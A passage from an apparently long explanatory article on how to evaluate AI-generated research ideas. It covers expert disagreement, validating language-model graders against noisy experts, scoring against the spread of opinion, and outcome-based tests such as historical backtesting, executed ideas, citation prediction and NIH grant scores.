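and alpha is at most 1 − 0.273/0.447, or 0.39. If the 56.8% already includes half credit for a tie against a win, as the paper's description suggests, alpha is at most 0.15. An alpha of 0.61 would be possible only if ties were much more common among the pairs that several experts judged, at 18% or more. The high alpha is therefore no reason to think that the experts agreed well after all.

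### What noise costs

Noisy votes make the better system look less superior than it is. If graders pick the better proposal with probability q, and one system's proposal is really better in a share w of pairs, that system will win

$$wq + (1 - w)(1 - q)$$

of the votes. The pairwise formula turns 56.8% agreement into a q of about 68%, leaving ties aside. A system that is really better 70% of the time would then win 0.7 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.32, or about 57% of the votes. The table shows how many comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

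| True win rate | Share of votes won | Comparisons needed, perfect graders | Comparisons needed, 68% graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61% | 20 | 170 |
| 70% | 57% | 50 | 380 |
| 60% | 54% | 190 | 1,500 |
| 55% | 52% | 780 | 6,100 |

The noise shrinks a system's measured lead over a 50% win rate to 0.36 of its true size (2 × 0.68 − 1). The number of comparisons needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so it rises almost eightfold.

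A fixed budget is better spent on new pairs than on repeat votes. If three graders judged each pair and the majority decided, the verdicts would be right 76% of the time instead of 68%, and about 180 pairs would be enough to detect the 70% win rate. But that takes 540 votes, while 380 are enough if each vote goes to a different pair. Repeat votes are worth paying for when the aim is to grade individual proposals.

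The 68% figure depends on the assumption that all pairs are equally hard, but the leaderboard shows that they are not. Its lowest-ranked system would lose to an average one 87% of the time. If graders were right 68% of the time on every pair, that system would lose at most 68% of the votes, even if all its proposals were worse. The experts must have been much more accurate when the proposals were far apart in quality, so noise mainly makes it harder to compare similar systems.

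### Automated graders that match the experts

Developers who can't afford thousands of expert votes often use a language model as the grader and check it against a small sample of expert grades. Liu, Tao and colleagues did this in *IdeaScientist* (2026) for a system that searches other fields for solutions to a research problem. Two experts scored 50 proposals written by nine systems, and the two experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56. The three best automated graders' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. The researchers considered this comparable to the correlation between the experts and concluded that language models are "a reasonable proxy for expert assessment".

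The figures are not directly comparable, because the average of two experts' scores contains less error than one expert's score. If a single score has a reliability of 0.56, the average has a reliability of 0.72. A third expert as good as the other two would correlate with that average at √(0.56 × 0.72), or 0.63, and a perfect judge would correlate with it at 0.85.

| Compared with | One expert | Average of two experts |
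|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| The three best automated graders | 0.45–0.52 | 0.51–0.59 |
| A perfect judge | 0.75 | 0.85 |

In both columns, the automated graders score somewhat below a typical expert and well below a perfect judge. But with only 50 proposals, the 95% interval for the experts' own correlation is about 0.33 to 0.73, so the graders could be as good as the experts or much worse.

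The models' scores also seem to agree with one another more than with the experts' scores. Each of five models' scores correlated at 0.67 to 0.78 with the average of the other four, which implies a correlation of about 0.63 between two individual models. The comparison is rough, because the correlations among models and those between models and experts may cover different proposals. But if it holds, the models' scores reflect some shared standard that the experts' scores do not, and averaging several models' scores would not remove it.

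Liu and colleagues also had people compare proposals from their trained system with those from rival systems on 50 papers, without knowing which system had written each proposal. This is closer to how they used the automated grader, which was to rank systems. The trained system beat every rival except DeepScientist by a statistically significant margin. The automated grader had scored DeepScientist 14 points lower than the trained system on a 100-point scale, mostly for lack of novelty. The human comparison doesn't show that the grader was wrong, since 50 pairs are barely enough to detect a 70% win rate even when the people judging make no mistakes.

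*Ideation Arena* reaches the opposite conclusion, that models are unreliable substitutes for experts, even though its results look better. Its 14 models judged the same pairs as the experts and matched their verdicts on overall quality 60% to 73% of the time, with half credit for ties. On the same scale, a second expert would score somewhere between 57% and 67%, depending on how the 56.8% agreement between experts was calculated. The best model therefore predicted an expert's vote better than another expert would, unless the benchmark combined several votes into some of its labels, which would make them easier to predict. Predicting votes better doesn't make the model a better judge of research. Between systems of similar strength, the models chose the longer proposal 59% of the time, slightly more often than the experts did.

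### Why matching noisy experts is weak evidence

An automated grader that ignores merit can agree with a noisy panel about as well as the experts agree with each other. Suppose again that two experts' scores correlate at 0.5, and that a shared taste for polished writing accounts for 0.2 of that 0.5. A grader that measured only polish, and measured it perfectly, would correlate at √0.2, or 0.45, with one expert and at 0.52 with the average of the two. The second figure is higher than the experts' correlation with each other, so the grader would pass by the standard used for *IdeaScientist*.

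Real labels show how noise can hide a grader's mistakes. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a task in which five people read each pair of sentences and labelled whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority vote and the majority of 20 answers from a Claude model, so the model looked as good as a person. It no longer did when the researchers sorted the items by how far the people agreed.

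| Items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha, model with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model seemed to beat the people only on items where the people disagreed, which is partly arithmetic. Two people who give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question have 0% agreement, but any third answer, even a random one, must match one of them. The people's perfect agreement in the middle row is also true by construction, because that row includes only items on which all five agreed. A sixth person would not always have agreed with them. Still, the model gave a different answer on 11% of these items, and most of those answers were probably mistakes. The model's repeated answers had an alpha of 0.97 with one another, so these mistakes were consistent rather than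 random. Elangovan and colleagues point out that agreement statistics are not designed to detect consistent errors.

A developer can check a grader of research proposals the same way, by testing it on the clearest cases. TASTE ran this kind of test, and even the best model fell well short of the researchers.

Another solution is to test whether a model agrees with a group of human graders as well as another human does. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out each human grader in turn and checks whether the model or the omitted grader agrees better with the rest. The model passes if it matches or beats at least half of the human graders, after a small allowance for being cheaper. On nine of the ten data sets tested, at least one model passed.

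Their test requires the same people to grade every item, which expert panels rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws at least three human grades per item, replaces one with the model's grade and recalculates alpha. With three grades per item, the model passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. Across 18 models and 20 data sets, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each.

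Either test would be a fairer check than comparing 0.56 with 0.59, but few panels that grade research proposals could use them. Both tests need at least three grades per item, while *IdeaScientist* had two experts and most of the computer science ideas in the study by Si and colleagues had two reviews. Omar and colleagues also recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 among the human graders, because below that they agree too little for a model to preserve their agreement. Many expert panels are near or below that threshold. Both tests also compare the model with what the graders have in common, so a model that shares their bias would pass more easily.

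Margins of error on leaderboards rarely account for these doubts about the grader. *LLMs Judging LLMs* observes that the usual practice allows for sampling error but not for uncertainty about the grader's quality. An automated grader can score enough proposals to make the sampling error tiny, but scoring more proposals doesn't reduce the grader's bias.

### Proposals with more than one defensible grade

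A careful expert may think "good" and "fair" are both reasonable grades for a proposal and pick one only because the form requires it. A mismatch between a grader and that expert then need not be an error by either of them, as we have assumed so far. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that making experts pick one grade can lead developers to choose the wrong automated grader.

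For example, suppose experts must label 100 proposals "promising" or "not promising". Only one label is defensible for 60 of them, and either is defensible for the other 40. Out of caution, the experts label all 40 "not promising". Grader A gets the 60 clear cases right but labels the other 40 "promising", so it matches the experts on 60% of the proposals. Grader B gets 15 of the clear cases wrong but labels the other 40 "not promising", so it matches them on 85%. A developer comparing these rates would choose B, although all of A's labels are defensible.

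The remedy is to let people mark every grade they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that automated graders chosen using single-grade ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using all the grades people considered reasonable. Collecting more single-grade ratings would not help, because the same ratings can come from experts who are sure and from experts who are choosing between two reasonable grades. Adding an "either" option does help. In simulations for an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, one rating per item with this option was as useful as three without it.

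Sets of grades capture one expert's uncertainty, but they would not settle the dispute between the two management scholars, because one would mark only "excellent" and the other only "weak". Plank argued in 2022 that such differences can be real and should be kept in the data. She calls them "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that at most one view can be right, and she reserves "error" for slips such as lapses of attention. She urges researchers to publish every person's label instead of only the majority's, and to test models against the whole range of answers.

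### Scoring against the spread of opinion

To be tested in this way, an automated grader has to predict what share of experts would give each grade. A common score is the cross-entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

where p_k is the share of experts who chose grade k and q_k is the share that the grader predicted. Lower is better. Suppose that ten experts read the question about remote work, and four call it excellent, two good and four weak. A grader that predicted exactly this split would score 1.05. A grader that was 80% sure of "good", the middle grade, would score 1.89, although it had the average right.

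The drawback is that a grader can do well by hedging. A grader with no knowledge of research that gave each of the three grades a one-third chance would score 1.10, almost as good as the perfect prediction. Over a whole benchmark, a perfect predictor of expert opinion can score only slightly better than a grader that guesses this way. Another score, the squared distance between the predicted shares and a single expert's grade, shows this most clearly. The best possible average for that score equals the rate at which two experts give different grades. For the management pitches, with four grades, two experts would differ about 71% of the time, so a perfect predictor of their opinions would score 0.71. A grader that always gave each grade a one-quarter chance would score 0.75.

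Comparing graders this way doesn't require a large panel for every proposal, since one vote on each of many proposals is enough to favour the better predictor on average. Describing a field's opinion of a particular proposal does require a large panel, because three experts chosen at random from a field evenly split between "excellent" and "weak" will be unanimous a quarter of the time.

Scoring against the spread of expert grades also treats every grade as a legitimate opinion, even those given by mistake. Some of the disagreements over the TASTE proposals came from simple misreadings, and a grader would have to predict these too. Plank regards separating errors from genuine variation as an unsolved problem. And if most experts underrate proposals from a rival school, a grader has to predict those low grades to get the best possible score.

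Predicting the spread of experts' grades isn't enough to decide which proposal to choose. A proposal that half the experts love and half dismiss can have the same average grade as one that everybody finds acceptable. A funder looking for a breakthrough might prefer the divisive proposal, while one who has to avoid failures might prefer the other.

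## Later outcomes as a substitute for graders

The grades so far have mostly been opinions about work whose value was still uncertain. A benchmark could instead grade work by its outcomes, such as whether later papers answer a research question, whether an experiment works, or how often other researchers cite the result. Gong and colleagues took a step toward this by using journal tiers as a criterion. If outcomes could replace graders, the benchmark would still be limited by the reliability of the outcome measure, but no longer by disagreement among experts.

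### Questions scored against later papers

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tests question generators by comparing their questions with later papers. A generator reads only papers published before a cutoff date and writes its questions. Mao then freezes the questions so that nobody can adjust them to fit later discoveries. For each question, a program finds the eight most similar papers from the following years, and a language model, GPT-4.1, reads their abstracts and assigns two labels. The first label marks the question as answered, partially addressed, posed by others but still open, or not addressed. The second records what happened to the question's premise, for example whether later evidence supported or refuted it.

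The test covers the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system, with a cutoff at the end of 2020. One of the ten pilot questions asked whether the unusually low water content reported for the planet HD 209458 b was real or an artefact of the analysis. By 2025 three independent analyses had found a normal amount of water, so the question counted as answered and its premise as refuted. Mao regards this as a success because the question had challenged a published conclusion that turned out to be wrong. But the generator's original wording took the low figure for granted. People who knew the later literature reworded the question before the freeze, which Mao acknowledges is a weakness.

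The main comparison uses 125 questions from each of several generators. The simplest gives GPT-4.1 a sample of abstracts and prompts it for valuable open questions. Another is a program with no language model that looks for pairs of conflicting abstracts, such as one reporting a molecule on a planet and one reporting that it was not found, and inserts the details into a fixed template. A combined version finds the same conflicts, but GPT-4.1 words the questions.

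| Source of the questions | Later papers engaged with them | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Conflicting papers, phrased by a language model | 74% | 39% | 13% |
| Conflicting papers, fixed template | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Highly cited papers, fixed template | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| Random papers, fixed template | 73% | 11% | 0% |

Later papers touched on nearly all of the language model's own questions but answered just 15% of them, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 11% for questions about random papers. Only 5% of the model's questions named a particular planet or other object, compared with 95% for the combined version. A broad question about a busy topic will almost always attract some related work, so related work alone is a poor measure of a question's quality.

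GPT-4.1's training data run to mid-2024, so it might have reproduced some of the answers from them. To check, Mao repeated the comparison at four cutoffs from 2010 to 2024. For the last cutoff, the later papers date from 2025 and 2026, after the training data end. The combined version's questions led to a refuted premise about 10% of the time both before and after that point, so memorization is unlikely to explain its lead.

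However, the combined version's wording may explain part of its higher score. It started from the same conflicts as the template but had more answers and many more refutations. Mao suggests that a crisp either/or question is easier to judge. If so, the higher score partly measures how easy a question is to label.

### Disagreement about what happened

Later papers' findings are on record, but somebody still has to decide whether they answered the question. Suppose a later study finds fewer promotions among remote staff at one company but doesn't test whether managers saw less of their work. One reader might call the question about remote work answered, while another might call it partially addressed because the mechanism is still unknown. Even if both called it answered, the scholar who thought the study would change nobody's mind could still say it hadn't been worth doing.

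Mao measured this disagreement on 90 questions. One human annotator was the lead author of one of the systems being tested, who was not an expert, and the other was a professional annotation team. Neither knew which system had written a question. They gave the same label less than half the time, and kappa was 0.17, both for the question's fate and for its premise. The 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.02 to 0.32, so agreement was poor even at the upper end.

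Two of the newer language models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same label for the fate of 67 of the 90 questions, a kappa of 0.60. A developer who checked the labels only by comparing models would have thought them more than three times as reliable as the human comparison suggests. Each of these two models had a kappa of 0.21 with the professional team and 0.02 with the non-expert. The model that agreed most with the professional team was GPT-4.1, at 0.26. The models may have applied the definitions more consistently than the people did, or they may share tendencies that have little to do with the evidence, and nobody has an answer key to check which.

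The labels also depend on details of the procedure. When Mao judged the ten pilot questions again with a larger collection of later papers, four labels changed. GPT-4.1 changed many of its verdicts when the label names were replaced with neutral codes and the definitions stayed the same. The kappa between its earlier and new verdicts was 0.57.

Labelling errors that depend on a question's wording are worse than random ones because they can create false differences between generators. Suppose one generator writes crisp questions and another writes vague ones, and later papers answer 10% of each. The labeller recognizes 80% of these answers, but it also wrongly marks 20% of the remaining crisp questions and 10% of the remaining vague ones as answered. The measured rates will be 26% for the crisp questions and 17% for the vague ones, although the generators are equally good.

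Mao's checks give some reassurance. When GPT-4.1 received papers retrieved for a different question, it wrongly reported engagement for 5 of 16 vague questions about highly cited papers but for only 1 of 16 questions from the combined generator. That error would favor vague questions over crisp ones, though the check tested for engagement in general rather than answers. Three different judges each found more answered questions from the combined generator than from the language model alone, but all three were OpenAI models and could share a preference for the combined generator's wording. Mao concludes that the percentages mean little unless the rater is named, and that the next version needs fewer labels, checkable conditions and a minimum level of human agreement.

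Some tests avoid such labels by measuring similarity between texts. *HindSight* (2026) counts a generated idea as matching a later paper if their texts are similar enough. But in Mao's comparison, later papers answered the language model's own questions hardly more often than the random questions, even though the model's questions were more similar to later papers. *HindSight* also set its cutoff at June 2023 for a model whose training data ran to December 2023, so the model may have been trained on six months of the papers it was supposed to anticipate.

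### Ideas carried out and graded again

A more direct test is to carry out the ideas. In their follow-up study, Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of their computer science ideas, 19 human and 24 AI-generated, to researchers interested in the topic. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

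| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9, 4.9 | 5.8, 4.7 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4, 4.5 | 5.7, 3.9 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8, 4.8 | 6.0, 4.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.6, 4.0 | 5.4, 3.4 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The early grades did not predict which source would do better. The AI ideas began with a clear lead on every score and ended slightly behind, although the final gap was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. Some of the first reviewers' comments suggest that they, as a group, overrated the AI ideas because they scored them as if the experiments would succeed. They also rarely mentioned missing comparisons or high computing costs, which the later reviewers noticed.

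The early grades also seem to have predicted individual ideas' later scores poorly, since the correlations between the two are close to zero or negative, but noisy scores and a small sample weaken this evidence. The first reviewers' average novelty score had a reliability of about 0.42. If the later reviewers were as consistent as those at conferences, the average of about four reviews would have a reliability of about 0.64. With these reliabilities, a perfect correlation between early and late novelty would appear as only about 0.5, and a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.26. With 24 AI ideas, the interval around the observed correlation of −0.02 runs from about −0.42 to 0.39. The early grades could therefore have had modest predictive value that the study was too small to detect.

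The second round also relied on human graders, and seeing the experimental results may have influenced their other judgements. The AI ideas' novelty scores fell by a full point and the human ideas' scores did not fall, even though a failed experiment does not make an idea less original.

Differences in execution may have mattered too. Researchers spent an average of 113 hours on each human idea and 94 on each AI idea, though reviewers rated the two groups' papers about equally faithful to the original plans. In six AI projects, researchers used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human participants, but removing these projects did not change the main result. Si and colleagues also excluded from the comparison what was arguably the clearest failure, an idea so vague that the researcher had to invent the method.

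### Experiments with a measurable winner

Some outcomes need much less interpretation. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that a published paper had compared on at least three standard tests. They counted the method that won on more of the tests as the better idea. Some labels were wrong, for example where a program had read a low error rate as a bad result, but human checkers could correct these by looking at the paper. Over four rounds of checking, the share of labels they found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%. Disputes over whether a later paper had "partially addressed" one of Mao's questions could not be settled so easily.

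Wen and colleagues asked 25 experts to predict the winner in 45 pairs from language research, with five experts per pair. The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing, while a model Wen's team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right 64.4% of the time. The difference is only seven pairs and could be due to chance. The model's 77% accuracy on the full test of 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence that it had learned something useful, but no experts took that test.

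Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement between NeurIPS reviewers. But each expert's own vote counted toward the majority, and five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time. The experts therefore agreed only a little more than chance would produce, and this agreement did not help them pick winners.

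Wen and colleagues tested the model on unpublished work by pairing ideas from the execution study by Si and colleagues with existing methods. The model picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 78%). The result is promising, but 33 pairs are too few to show that the model works on new ideas.

Whether an idea scored higher than another is also a narrow criterion. A method can raise a test score without answering a question anyone cares about, and a failed experiment can teach the field a lot. Researchers who publish a new method also choose which methods to compare it with, and may not publish if theirs scores worse. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its outcomes from public leaderboards, whose errors could carry over into its labels. None of these tests would help with the question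 about remote work, because no standard score measures whether it is important.

### Citations

Citations cover every kind of research, and counting them requires no panel. *TastyBench* uses how quickly papers gained citations in their first 15 months. Its developers collected 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models to reason, and had a model reduce each abstract to its core idea, without the results. Leading models from late 2025 then compared the ideas in pairs. The resulting rankings predicted citation speed poorly, and the developers concluded that the models did not have superhuman research taste.

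No people took the test, so it can't show how the models compare with them. The test is also difficult, because all the papers dealt with similar problems and had at least 20 citations, so many of the ideas were probably close in quality. The developers suspect that citation speed partly reflects authors' fame and access to computing power, and they note that publication had already filtered out most ideas that failed.

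A much larger test gave a more favourable result. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. On 1,000 new pairs, their best model was right 82.7% of the time, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. Accuracy was 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after those in the training pairs.

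These pairs were easier than those in *TastyBench*. In every test pair, one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. Like TASTE, the test therefore provides little evidence about how well models judge closely matched pairs. The models also read full abstracts, which usually report results, so a model could predict citations from a statement like "we improve accuracy by 20%" rather than from the problem formulation.

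Tong and colleagues tried to rule out fame by comparing papers linked to the same academic and, in a separate test, papers matched on topic. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the models probably learned more than which authors or topics are popular. But a paper can also attract citations because it appeared at the right moment or came with useful software. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) argues from earlier research that citation counts reflect visibility, prestige and professional networks more than quality. At NeurIPS, reviewers' scores for accepted papers had almost no relationship with later citations, perhaps partly because citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

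Tong and colleagues then used one of their trained judges to train a model that proposes ideas. Its ideas beat those of the untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, but three other language models did the grading. Nobody has carried out the ideas, so there are no resulting papers whose citations could be counted. The outcome data helped to train the judge, but evaluating the new ideas still required graders.

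### Grant scores and later productivity

Funders can use decades of outcomes to check whether expert scores predict what a grant will produce. The largest analysis, from 2015, covered more than 130,000 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008. It compared grants reviewed by the same committee in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications, funding and institutions. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer papers among the most cited 1%. The reviewers therefore seem to have found useful information in the proposals that was not in the applicants' records.

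Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20%, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Among these, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant with citations above the median was compared with one below it, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Among grants with the best possible percentile score, 17% produced no citations.

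The two findings are more compatible than they seem. In the reanalysis, each percentile point corresponded to an average difference of 9.6 citations, so ten points corresponded to about 96, a substantial difference when the median grant produced about 128. But citations vary so much among grants that the scores are nearly useless for predicting how any one grant will turn out. The scores could still help a funder choosing thousands of grants, because the average difference would add up over many decisions.

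Fang and colleagues also point out that timing may explain some of the relationship. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, and newer grants tended to have better scores because funding had become more competitive. This affects their own estimate more than the 2015 analysis, because they could not adjust for the year.

Because of range restriction and attenuation, the correlation of about 0.09 in the reanalysis also understates how well reviewers judge research. If reliability were 0.2 for the panel scores of such strong proposals and 0.6 for citations, even a perfect correlation between quality and influence would show up as only about 0.35. Correcting the observed 0.09 for this would give a true correlation of about 0.25, which is still modest.

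Both analyses leave out the rejected proposals, so neither can measure how many good projects the NIH turned down. Productivity depends on the laboratory as well as the proposal. A skilled team can publish useful work after its original plan fails, and citations to that work will then make the plan look good.

### The cost of relying on outcomes

The cleanest test of a question generator is to compare its questions with papers published later, which takes years. In August 2026, Mao froze a set of 200 questions from four generators, to be compared with papers published from 2027 to 2030. No current model can have seen those papers in training, but scoring cannot begin before 2031, and by then the models that wrote the questions will be outdated. Tests on older literature can be scored immediately, but a model may have seen the outcomes during training.

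Grading by outcomes also favors questions that the field was ready to study. One of Mao's pilot questions concerned carbon dioxide on planets around the star TRAPPIST-1, and nobody could test it before the James Webb Space Telescope began work. If the telescope had been delayed by five years, the same question would have counted as ignored. Questions on popular topics have an advantage, because many researchers will work on those topics whether or not a particular question is any good.

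When a project fails, the idea may be bad or the team may have carried it out badly. Si and colleagues assigned each idea to one researcher, so their results cannot separate these causes for a single idea. Giving every idea to two independent teams would help, but would double the work. Even with one researcher per idea, a study needs about 63 ideas from each of two sources to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them. At 103 hours per idea, this comes to about 13,000 hours of work, before anyone reviews the papers.

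AI agents can now run many machine learning experiments without a person, which reduces the labour but not the computing power required. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which tests whether models can predict experimental results, uses records covering more than 2,600 experiments and 171,000 hours on H100 processors, or about 65 hours per experiment. An agent may also fail with an idea that a better researcher could have made work. Faster programming would save little time in a clinical trial or a ten-year study of careers.

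The hardest problem is that most ideas have no outcome because nobody tries them. Researchers and funders choose the ideas they find promising, so a benchmark built from completed work reflects their preferences even without graders. It can show whether a model predicts success among the ideas people chose, but not whether it would identify a good idea that everyone else had passed over. To test that, someone would also have to carry out a random sample of the rejected ideas, including many that experts consider a waste of time.
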